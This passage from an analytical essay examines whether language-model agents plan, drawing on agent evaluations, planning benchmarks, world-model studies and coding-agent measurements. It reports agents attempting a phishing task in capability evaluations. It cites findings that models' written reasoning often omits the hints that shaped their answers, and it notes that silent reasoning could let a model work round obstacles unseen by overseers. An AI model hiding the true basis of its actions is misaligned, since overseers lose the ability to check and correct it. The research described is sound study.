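Some of the failures provide almost no evidence about planning. One of the twelve tasks was to count the dogs in a picture, but these agents could not see pictures, so they had to find or build software that could. A security check stopped the phishing agent at one hosting company. Weng observed that much of AutoGPT's code existed only to parse the model's output, which was often in the wrong format. BabyAGI didn't stop partly because Nakajima designed it to run continuously. It also tended to discard its own task list, which is a better reason to doubt that it was planning.

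Loops are harder to diagnose. An agent may repeat a failed attempt because the record of it has dropped out of the context window. AutoGPT's window held only 4,000 words, so it probably often failed this way. But if the record is still in the window and the agent issues the same command again, it is not selecting actions by their predicted outcomes, because the obvious prediction is that the command will fail again.

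The ARC Evals runs suggest that short memory was not the whole problem. The GPT-4 agent with subagents had a context window of about 32,000 tokens, yet it looped or repeated failing commands in six of the eight tasks it didn't complete. The pre-release version had room for only about 6,000 words and looped less often. The numbers are small and the two models differed, but if short memory were the main cause, the pre-release version should have looped more. Kinniment and colleagues had also set the models to always choose the most probable token, which may have made repetition worse.

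A missing world model caused fewer failures than one might expect. In one clear case of such a failure, the pre-release GPT-4 agent was looking for the results of Austria's 2022 presidential election and decided to wait until they were out, probably because its training text ended before the vote. The Claude agent made a more serious mistake when it had to ensure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed where the scaffold was instead of looking, then issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real scaffold had been on that machine.

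In other cases the agent had the relevant fact but didn't use it, apparently because it failed to pick it out as relevant. For example, agents often delegated a job without passing on the passwords it required. Yet the GPT-4 agents that delegated had been told in their prompt that a subagent could not see its parent's earlier actions and needed to receive any critical information in a message.

Some failures were more ordinary mistakes in execution. Two agents failed to make the scaffold restart because they never started the service that runs scheduled jobs. One of them also described the steps of the phishing attack without carrying them out.

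The invented results are the best evidence that these systems were often still plan generators. AutoGPT in effect wrote an observation instead of waiting for one from the environment, although an agent trying to improve the tutorial would have had a use for real feedback. In ordinary documents, a sentence about gathering feedback is usually followed by one about what the feedback showed, so a model that is continuing a document will write the second sentence whether or not anyone gave feedback.

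By Carlsmith's predictive standard, the agents of 2023 qualified as planners only over short stretches. Someone who assumed that AutoGPT was planning would correctly expect it to do research before writing, but would often be wrong to expect it to try something else after the third identical error. The agents did have a weak ability to correct themselves. Kinniment and colleagues saw them recover from mistakes, especially when an error message explained what had gone wrong.

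### What people concluded, and what happened next

One conclusion was that language models are the wrong kind of system to be agents. Sarah Constantin argued for a careful version of this view in 2023. She expected human-level AI with real agency to be more than ten years away, and doubted that language models or other current research would produce adequate world models, causal reasoning, or goals that stay the same when the system's understanding of the world changes.

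Others thought the loop was fine and the models weren't good enough yet. Piltch wrote that if the language models got better, the agents would too. Kinniment and colleagues thought that agents' tendency to get stuck in repetitive loops was unlikely to improve predictably as models grew, but that further training and better scaffolds could produce much more competent agents.

Scores on the GAIA benchmark roughly show how agents improved afterwards. AutoGPT scored about 5% overall in 2023. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reports 40.5% for a system that combined GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is 64.8%, on the 165 public questions. These results, and the large increase since then in the length of tasks that agents can finish, refute the claim that language models cannot work as agents. Constantin's forecast was about something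 more demanding, and the ten years it covers have not passed.

The prediction that better models would fix the loop held up much better, although scaffolds changed too. Results in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* partly separate the two effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% in one scaffold, and 64.2% in the same scaffold with its reasoning effort set to high. But OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher in that scaffold on low effort (58.2%) than in another scaffold on high effort (55.8%). Scaffolds still matter in 2026, at least on unfamiliar problems. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) finds clear benefits from automatically revising the scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the agent must work out the rules and goal itself.

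Models also improved in a more specific way than Piltch's remark suggested, through training on outcomes. An agent that repeats a failing command until its budget runs out earns no reward, so this training directly discourages loops, while training on text alone does not. Kinniment and colleagues, who expected so much from further training, were probably closest to the truth. Other old problems now have routine fixes. *RoboARCade* (2026), a test of agents that control simulated robots, relies on the agents' own scaffolds to compact the context, and ends an attempt when the agent declares the task done or runs out of time or steps.

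None of this establishes that the newer agents choose actions by predicting outcomes. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA scores only the final answer, not the steps leading to it, so a system's score could improve greatly through better tools, memory and habits. Tests such as PlanBench, which remove the tools and require only a valid plan, measure more directly whether agents predict outcomes.

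## Do language models have world models, and do they use them to plan?

PlanBench tests whether a language model can plan without tools, notes or second attempts. The model reads the rules of a small artificial world, a starting position and a goal, and must write out every action needed to get from the start to the goal. A program then checks each step. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built the test in 2022, and its results became some of the best evidence for his view that language models cannot plan.

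### Stacking blocks, plain and disguised

The simplest PlanBench problems come from Blocksworld, an old toy problem in AI in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic with different words. For example, picking a block up from the table becomes "attack", and "on top of" becomes "craves". Here is one problem in both forms, with its solution.

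| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange; red, orange and yellow are on the table | b craves c; planet a, planet c, planet d |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | c craves b |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The disguised prompt defines every action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. For example, an object can be attacked only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold, meaning that the block has nothing on top of it and is on the table, and the hand is empty. A solver therefore has all the information it needs to solve the puzzle by working out the consequences of actions, but the disguise removes most of the help it would get from having read many block-stacking puzzles.

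Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave 600 problems with three to five blocks to a range of models, in both forms. These are the percentages that four of the models solved without a worked example:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 0.8 |
| o1-preview | 98 | 53 |

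The first three models learned mainly by imitating text. Kambhampati explains their scores as approximate retrieval, in which the model finds something in its training that resembles the problem and adapts it. In Communications of the ACM, he compared this to answering the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but a candidate who answers it well today has probably just practised on lists of interview questions. He disguises the words in a problem to test the model on something it hasn't practised.

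Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the key to the disguise, so that it could translate each strange word back into talk of blocks. Language models are very good at translation, yet GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. So the failures probably weren't just due to confusing wording, which people would struggle with too. For models of that generation, Kambhampati's explanation seems mostly right.

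It fits o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, much less well. The model solved 37% of the problems even when random strings of letters replaced all the names. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that it was an approximate reasoner instead of an approximate retriever, but doubted that it was a robust one. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, its score fell to 24%, even with the original names. When they altered 100 problems so that no solution existed, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54 others. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

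### The newest planning results

Some models now come close to solving PlanBench. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averages 97% across four of the benchmark's problem sets, two of them disguised, without outside help. The smaller GPT-5-mini averages 77%, with large differences between sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than when agents translated the problem into a formal language for a planning program, so results still vary even among recent models.

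Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers compared the models with the competition's winning planners, the strongest of which was Scorpion Maidu. These planners had 30 minutes per task.

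| | Tasks solved, plain | Tasks solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Retrieval could still explain part of Gemini's performance. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning on the disguised tasks and found that in four of the eight domains it often recognised the underlying puzzle from its structure. For instance, it identified the box-pushing game Sokoban although every word had changed. In the four domains it never recognised, the disguise reduced the number of tasks Gemini solved from 141 to 134, a loss of 5%. In the four it did recognise, the number fell from 104 to 97, a loss of about 7%. If Gemini's success depended on recognising the puzzle, the loss should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise, so these results are hard to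 reconcile with the view that the model is only looking up old solutions.

Gemini may solve planning tasks without searching through possible futures. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, a method that always works and needs almost no foresight. The models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Corrêa and colleagues counted only solved tasks, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at noticing that no plan exists.

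Even so, language models can now produce valid plans for some unfamiliar problems. Some of the plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. To write a valid plan that long, a model must somehow keep track of what each action changes. But the prompt supplied the rules, so these tests show that a language model can apply a world model it is given. They don't show that it has a world model of its own, or that it would use plans to choose its own actions, as a planner does, rather than only generate them.

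### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, subject to rules about who may be left with whom.

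On the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones and sometimes did worse. They did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones their accuracy fell to roughly zero, as the ordinary models' accuracy had on smaller puzzles. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower but went wrong before move 50 on a twelve-disk one, which is odd for a system following a general method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

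Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve such cases. He also argued that the Tower of Hanoi failures were caused by the length of the answer. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

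Lawsen's first objection is correct. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated River Crossing with only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

His second objection is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for eight disks takes some 2,600 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen conceded in a revised version that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking for only a few moves at a time. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies took turns, they had trouble with four or more, often moving disks back and forth endlessly without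 breaking a rule. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that no answer reached the length limit, so length limits could not be the main cause of the failures.

The Tower of Hanoi failure was real, but it was a failure of execution. The models could write the method as a program, and giving them the method did not improve their results. They lost track of the puzzle's state while writing out the moves, a problem that an agent with a shell can often avoid by running code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that on deep problems about circuits, frontier models got about 1% right unaided and 88% right when they could run code. However, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a retriever would also be good at writing the program. The dispute therefore provides little evidence for or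 against planning.

### Good directions from a strange map

A system could learn how its world works from examples, without being given the rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan. They wrote each ride as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns ("north, north-east, east"), and trained language-model-style networks from scratch to predict the next turn without giving them a map.

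Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. However, legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high. A program that picked columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

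They therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination still ahead. The shortest-route network passed only 10% of the time, while a network trained on random routes through the city passed 50% of the time. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the second network's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

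Because of these faults, the shortest-route network handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal detours, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. This is what one would expect from a system that has learned good routes but can't work out new ones. The network trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours.

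For two years people cited this as a case of competent behaviour without a coherent world model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the network trained on random wanderings and found an accurate map inside it. They could read the taxi's current corner from the network's internal activity, and the representation of each corner almost always contained the correct legal moves. To check that the network used this map, they edited its activity so that the taxi's recorded position was next to the destination. The network then gave directions from the new position. They also found an internal representation of the direction to the destination. When they disabled it, the turns were still legal, but the taxi could no longer reach distant places.

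Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's errors to a faulty internal representation of its current location. The network represents thousands of corners in a small internal space, so similar corners overlap. On rides much longer than those in its training, the signal for the true corner weakens, and another corner's signal can become stronger. Strengthening the right signal or removing the noise eliminated much of the error. In Vafa's test with two routes to the same corner, the network represented the correct corner after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including pairs on which it failed the test.

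This overturns part of the original conclusion and shows why behavioural failures are hard to interpret. A network can produce a bad route because its map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position. But the network found to have a good map was already the most robust one in Vafa's experiments, so this result is no reason to think the shortest-route network has a good map too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the task with networks about as large as Vafa's smaller ones but four times as deep, and found that depth helped substantially. Some of the incoherence may therefore have come from the design of Vafa's networks.

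The mechanisms that Beckmann and colleagues describe are also modest. The map favours legal turns and the compass favours turns toward the destination, but neither compares whole routes. A driver who always takes the legal street that points most nearly toward the Empire State Building uses a world model but does little planning.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment.

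The environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action *a* in each state *s*, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be *s′*. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities with limited error. Richens and colleagues assume that the number of states is finite, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

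A goal can be a sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. This is what "bounded regret" means here, and δ is the permitted rate of failure relative to the best. Given all this, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate every probability in the environment with an error of at most

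√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For an outcome with a 30% chance and a δ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.23 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 100. Agents that manage longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot's gripper succeeds in picking up a box 30% of the time, and the observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the robot a choice of two goals for 100 tries, which are to pick up the box at most *r* times or to pick it up more than *r* times. The robot's first action commits it to one goal. If *r* is 10, a competent robot chooses "more than 10", and if *r* is 50, it chooses "at most 50". As the observer raises *r* one step at a time, an ideal robot switches at 30, since that is the most even split, and the observer can infer the 30% success rate from the switch. A less competent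 robot may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in the estimate. Repeating the procedure for every action and outcome recovers the whole model.

The result does not apply to short-sighted agents, because they never have to weigh probabilities in this way. An agent whose goal concerns only the next state just needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it. It can know that the left gripper is better than the right one without knowing whether their chances of success are 30% and 20% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no useful limits on what the probabilities could be.

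Real agents do not meet the assumptions as stated. A coding agent sees a few files at a time, its choices are partly random, other people change the code while it works, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state, although the estimate is less accurate for random choices and δ must be below one half. The requirement that an agent be competent at every goal may matter less than it appears to. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed some goals completely, and still recovered a good model from them as long as their average performance was high. The harder problem is that nobody knows what the best possible agent would achieve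 on an open-ended task, so nobody can measure a real agent's regret on one.

A deeper limit, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge, is that they prove the agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent uses it. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and every history in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. Such an agent still seems to count as a planner by Carlsmith's predictive standard, since treating it as one would predict its behaviour for every goal. But this means the theorem adds little to the case for planning, because any agent shown to meet its conditions would already have met Carlsmith's standard. The theorem does make it hard for sceptics to maintain that agents could become reliable at long and varied tasks with virtually no world model.

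### Plans inside the network

The best evidence that a system uses its predictions comes from interfering with them, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written the first word of that line. A system that planned only one word ahead would have looked for a rhyme only after writing most of the line.

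They then suppressed that activity, and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" and didn't rhyme. The changes affected the words leading up to the end of the line as well as the last word, so the model had evidently been writing toward a particular last word. Carlsmith had warned that a model's text might not reveal whether it plans, but here researchers could tell by examining the model's internal activity. The plan was very small, though, since it covered one line of verse and its objective was only to end on a particular word.

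Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to planning in the ordinary sense. They studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban purely from reward. It was "model-free", meaning that nobody had built a world model or a search procedure into it. They looked in the network's internal activity for concepts that a plan would need, such as which way it would push a box, and found that it formed candidate plans before acting. Altering these plans changed what it did. The network also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect if it were planning rather than reacting by reflex. Its method resembled a search running forward from the boxes and backward from their targets at the same time.

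This result addresses the worry that outcome training might only ever produce habits, because in at least one case it produced a planner without anyone specifying that it should. But the network isn't a language model, and Sokoban has simple rules and mistakes that are often permanent, so foresight probably helps more there than in most coding work. Neither study followed a language-model agent through a real task, and the Manhattan study, the most detailed of the three on world models, concerns a network that can only give directions.

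### Do written plans cause what follows?

Reading what language-model agents write before they act seems to be an easier way to see how they decide what to do. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It often looks like planning, with options, their predicted results and a choice among the options. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

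A model's written reasoning is often incomplete and can leave out the consideration that determined its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic study, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These omissions make it harder to find an agent's objective by reading its reasoning, but they leave open whether the steps it does write down have any effect.

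Some of the reasoning that language models write out has very little effect on their answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers cut out half of a model's reasoning and its performance barely fell. Kambhampati's group draws the strongest conclusion. Its position paper for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 urges researchers to stop describing these intermediate tokens as thinking. Kambhampati thinks the text may help the model reach an answer without meaning what it appears to mean.

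The deletion result could also be explained by surplus text in the reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reasoning models often reach the right solution early and then go on exploring wrong ones. If much of the text is surplus, one can delete a lot of it without affecting the answer, and the model may still rely on the remaining half. Testing this would require changing the content of a step instead of removing it, and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

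In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, psychologists at New York University and their colleagues (Chen, Li et al., 2026) measured how far ahead models look in their written reasoning. They turned the reasoning into search trees, which are diagrams of the moves a player considers and what might follow from each, and found the planning short-sighted. A model can evidently write about the distant future without looking very far ahead when it chooses what to do.

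Still, writing out their reasoning does help models solve problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied how models perform when they aren't allowed to do so. Its paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures the length of a problem by how long it takes people, and finds that the length models can handle without written reasoning doubles about once a year. An earlier study of software tasks found a doubling every 182 days when models could write out their reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since then to written reasoning.

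Even at the slow end of the estimates, the silent figure reaches almost ten minutes by 2030. A person can think of a way round an obstacle in that time, and if a model did so silently, no overseer could read how. But ten minutes is far less than the hours of work that agents now complete, so if an agent follows a plan over hours of work, most of the planning probably has to pass through its written reasoning, its notes or the files it edits. Researchers can alter all of these and watch what the agent does next, which makes a long-running agent easier to test for planning than the rhyming model was.

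## Do coding agents plan toward a goal when they write and repair software?

Software is the best place to look for planning in a working agent. The goal is fairly easy to check, because a program either behaves as its users need or doesn't. The agent gets feedback within seconds, so a log of its work contains everything it tried, the results and how it responded. A change to one file can also break another that the agent has never opened, so an agent that ignores the consequences of its edits should soon run into errors.

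Quick feedback from tests makes the evidence harder to interpret, though. An agent that runs the tests after every edit can discover what an edit does without having predicted it. If it has a working program after an hour, it may have foreseen the effects of its changes, or it may have kept guessing until the tests passed, and guessing doesn't meet Carlsmith's condition.

### One repair, three ways to reach it

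Django, a popular framework for building websites, had a small fault in its login code. The function that checks a username and password searched the database for the user even when it had received no username. A two-line fix made the function return early if either the username or the password was missing.

The hard part is deciding where to put the two lines. On some websites, people sign in with something other than a username, such as an email address. The username is then empty when the function starts, and the function fills it in a moment later. The two lines can safely go just after that step, but at the very top of the function they would prevent anyone on those sites from logging in.

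An agent working on this fault would explore the code, form a hypothesis about the cause, make an edit, run the tests and revise the edit if something fails. These steps make up most long coding tasks, where they may recur hundreds of times.

Running the tests takes no understanding of the program, and exploring takes little, since it is sensible in any program to search for the words in the bug report and open whatever turns up. The hypothesis seems to need at least a partial model of the program because it is a claim about how the program behaves, although an agent may simply recognise a common fault. Prediction matters most in the edit, because the agent has to choose where to put the two lines before it sees what they do. If the agent understands the function, it can revise the edit by working out why the email logins failed and moving the lines down, but it could also move them around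 without understanding the function until the failures stop.

So an agent could put the lines in the right place through foresight or through trial and error, and the finished code would be identical. It could also remember the repair from its training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when given a fragment of this bug report, recalled the two lines with their exact condition. But it put them at the very top of the function, which is the wrong place, so memory supplied only the easy part of the repair here.

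### The rise and decline of SWE-bench

The Django fault comes from SWE-bench, which was for a long time the standard test of coding agents. The original 2023 version has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects, including 850 from Django, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). Each problem gives the agent a real report from a project's users and the code as it stood before the fix, and the agent has to produce a change. A program then runs one set of tests to check that the fault is gone and another to check that everything else still works.

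The agent never sees those tests, so it can't keep adjusting its answer until it passes them. It can still run the project's existing tests or write its own.

Many of the original problems turned out to be unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had checked. In early 2025 the best models solved 40–52% of them, according to METR (2026). A year later the record was 80.9%, but it had risen only six percentage points in the previous six months.

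OpenAI then looked at 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. An agent that knew only what the descriptions contained could therefore have expected to solve about 84% of the set at most, and the record was already close to that.

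Some models used information that wasn't in the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One needed a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included that setting and traced it to the release notes of a later version of Django. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same.

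Memorised repairs weaken the case for planning more than badly written tests do, because they make an agent look like a planner on problems where it had no need to plan, whereas bad tests only make it look worse than it is. Nobody can tell from the total score how many problems were solved from memory. The rise in scores from about half to 80.9% must reflect some real improvement, since the tasks that agents can finish have become much longer over the same period, but it doesn't measure how much of that improvement was in foresight.

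OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found much less memorisation, but later found faults in that benchmark too. Developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to check one particular solution, and these tests often reject other good ones.

### Would the maintainers accept the change?

Code that passes a fair test can still be unsuitable for a project. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. Nearly all the changes had passed the automated tests. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers did not know which changes people had written.

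Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human changes that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

Whether a rejected change is evidence of poor foresight depends on why it was rejected. A change that breaks other parts of the program suggests that the agent failed to foresee an effect, and so usually does one that leaves the original fault in place. A change that is too wordy or ignores the project's conventions is not evidence either way. METR found all three kinds. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main improvement was that many changes that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems.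 That is roughly what one would expect if the models were getting better at predicting what their code would do but had not yet learned the style each project wants.

METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which human developers normally get, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems with style. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, so they gave the agents little to plan.

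FrontierCode, a newer test from the coding company Cognition, aims to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that this is what to measure because models have already shown they can write correct code. The agent works alone on a single issue in a real project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the agent's change must then pass hidden tests and meet a list of criteria that maintainers wrote. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything, and whether it fits the project's style and conventions.

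An agent can fail a test like this through poor foresight or poor taste, and its overall score doesn't distinguish between them. *CodeTaste* comes closer to separating the two. It contains 100 large refactorings, which are reorganisations of code that leave its behaviour unchanged. Each affects about 90 files and 2,600 lines on average, so a careless early decision can cause problems in many places. Agents did reasonably well when they had detailed instructions, but much worse when they knew only which part of the code needed improving and had to choose the changes themselves.

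Under those looser instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9% for agreement with the human developers' changes. Adding a separate planning stage before any editing raised this to 15.1%. This suggests that planning affected the result, although the extra stage also gave the model more time to think about the problem. The low scores are harder to interpret, because there are many sensible ways to reorganise a program, and an agent that foresaw every consequence might still choose a different one from the developers.

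### OpenAI's measurements of its own agents

In these tests, somebody has chosen the task and tidied it up in advance. OpenAI has also published figures on the work its own researchers give to coding agents, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a second *Research acceleration* report in November. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, used an AI agent to classify their outcomes, and left out those with an uncertain result.

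Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. These task lengths measure how long a person would work, and an agent may need much less or much more time.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. Monitoring a process and reacting to problems takes less foresight than writing intricate new code, so the gap is consistent with agents being weak at foresight. But the two jobs differ in many other ways, so the gap alone can't establish that weakness.

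One advantage of these figures is that they come from real work, much of which must have involved private code whose repairs no model could have read on a public website. An obvious weakness is that one AI system judged the work of others. Another is that, as OpenAI warned, its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. People who learn what agents are good at will naturally give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same.

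According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Researchers may therefore have done some of the planning in those tasks. An intervention could be a new plan from someone who saw that the agent was on the wrong track, or a fact that the agent had no way to find out. Only the first is evidence against the agent's ability to plan, and a count of interventions doesn't distinguish the two.

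OpenAI also classified the text that its agents produced by type of research activity, and found that high-level planning made up only a "minimal fraction" of it. This is weak evidence against planning, because the scheme's most strategic category covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. An hour that an agent spent working out how to repair a program safely would presumably count as building. The small fraction mostly reflects which decisions researchers delegate, and it is a rough measure even of that, since a decision that takes one sentence can determine a month of work.

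People still make these decisions themselves. *rTaste* (2026) notes that METR looked at how four leading AI companies use agents and saw no sign that any had handed over choices about research direction or spending. The companies may have good reason to keep these choices. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

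None of this counts against agentic planning as Carlsmith defines it. An agent that works out how to reach a goal somebody else chose is still planning, just as an architect is when designing a house to a client's brief. But the evidence does suggest that coding agents plan mostly in separate episodes, and that people supply the longer-term direction.

### Choosing experiments before seeing the results

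Testing whether agents choose well in advance is easier when a different agent carries out their choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for AI research. A model called the Researcher decides which experiments to run but can't run code itself. It describes each experiment to a second agent, the Coder, which runs it and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers shouldn't come from differences in programming skill.

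The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep them secret, so no model can have memorised a solution. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip. Experiments count toward that limit but the Researcher's thinking doesn't, so it helps to think before running anything.

Twenty-four human experts took the Researcher's role under the same limits, at least two for each task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. A model's compute multiplier compares how much chip time the human and the model needed to do equally well:

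M = C_human(s) / C_model(s)

Here s is the worse of the two final scores, and C is the number of hours taken to reach it. If the expert finished after 40 hours with a score that the model had reached after 20, M is 2.

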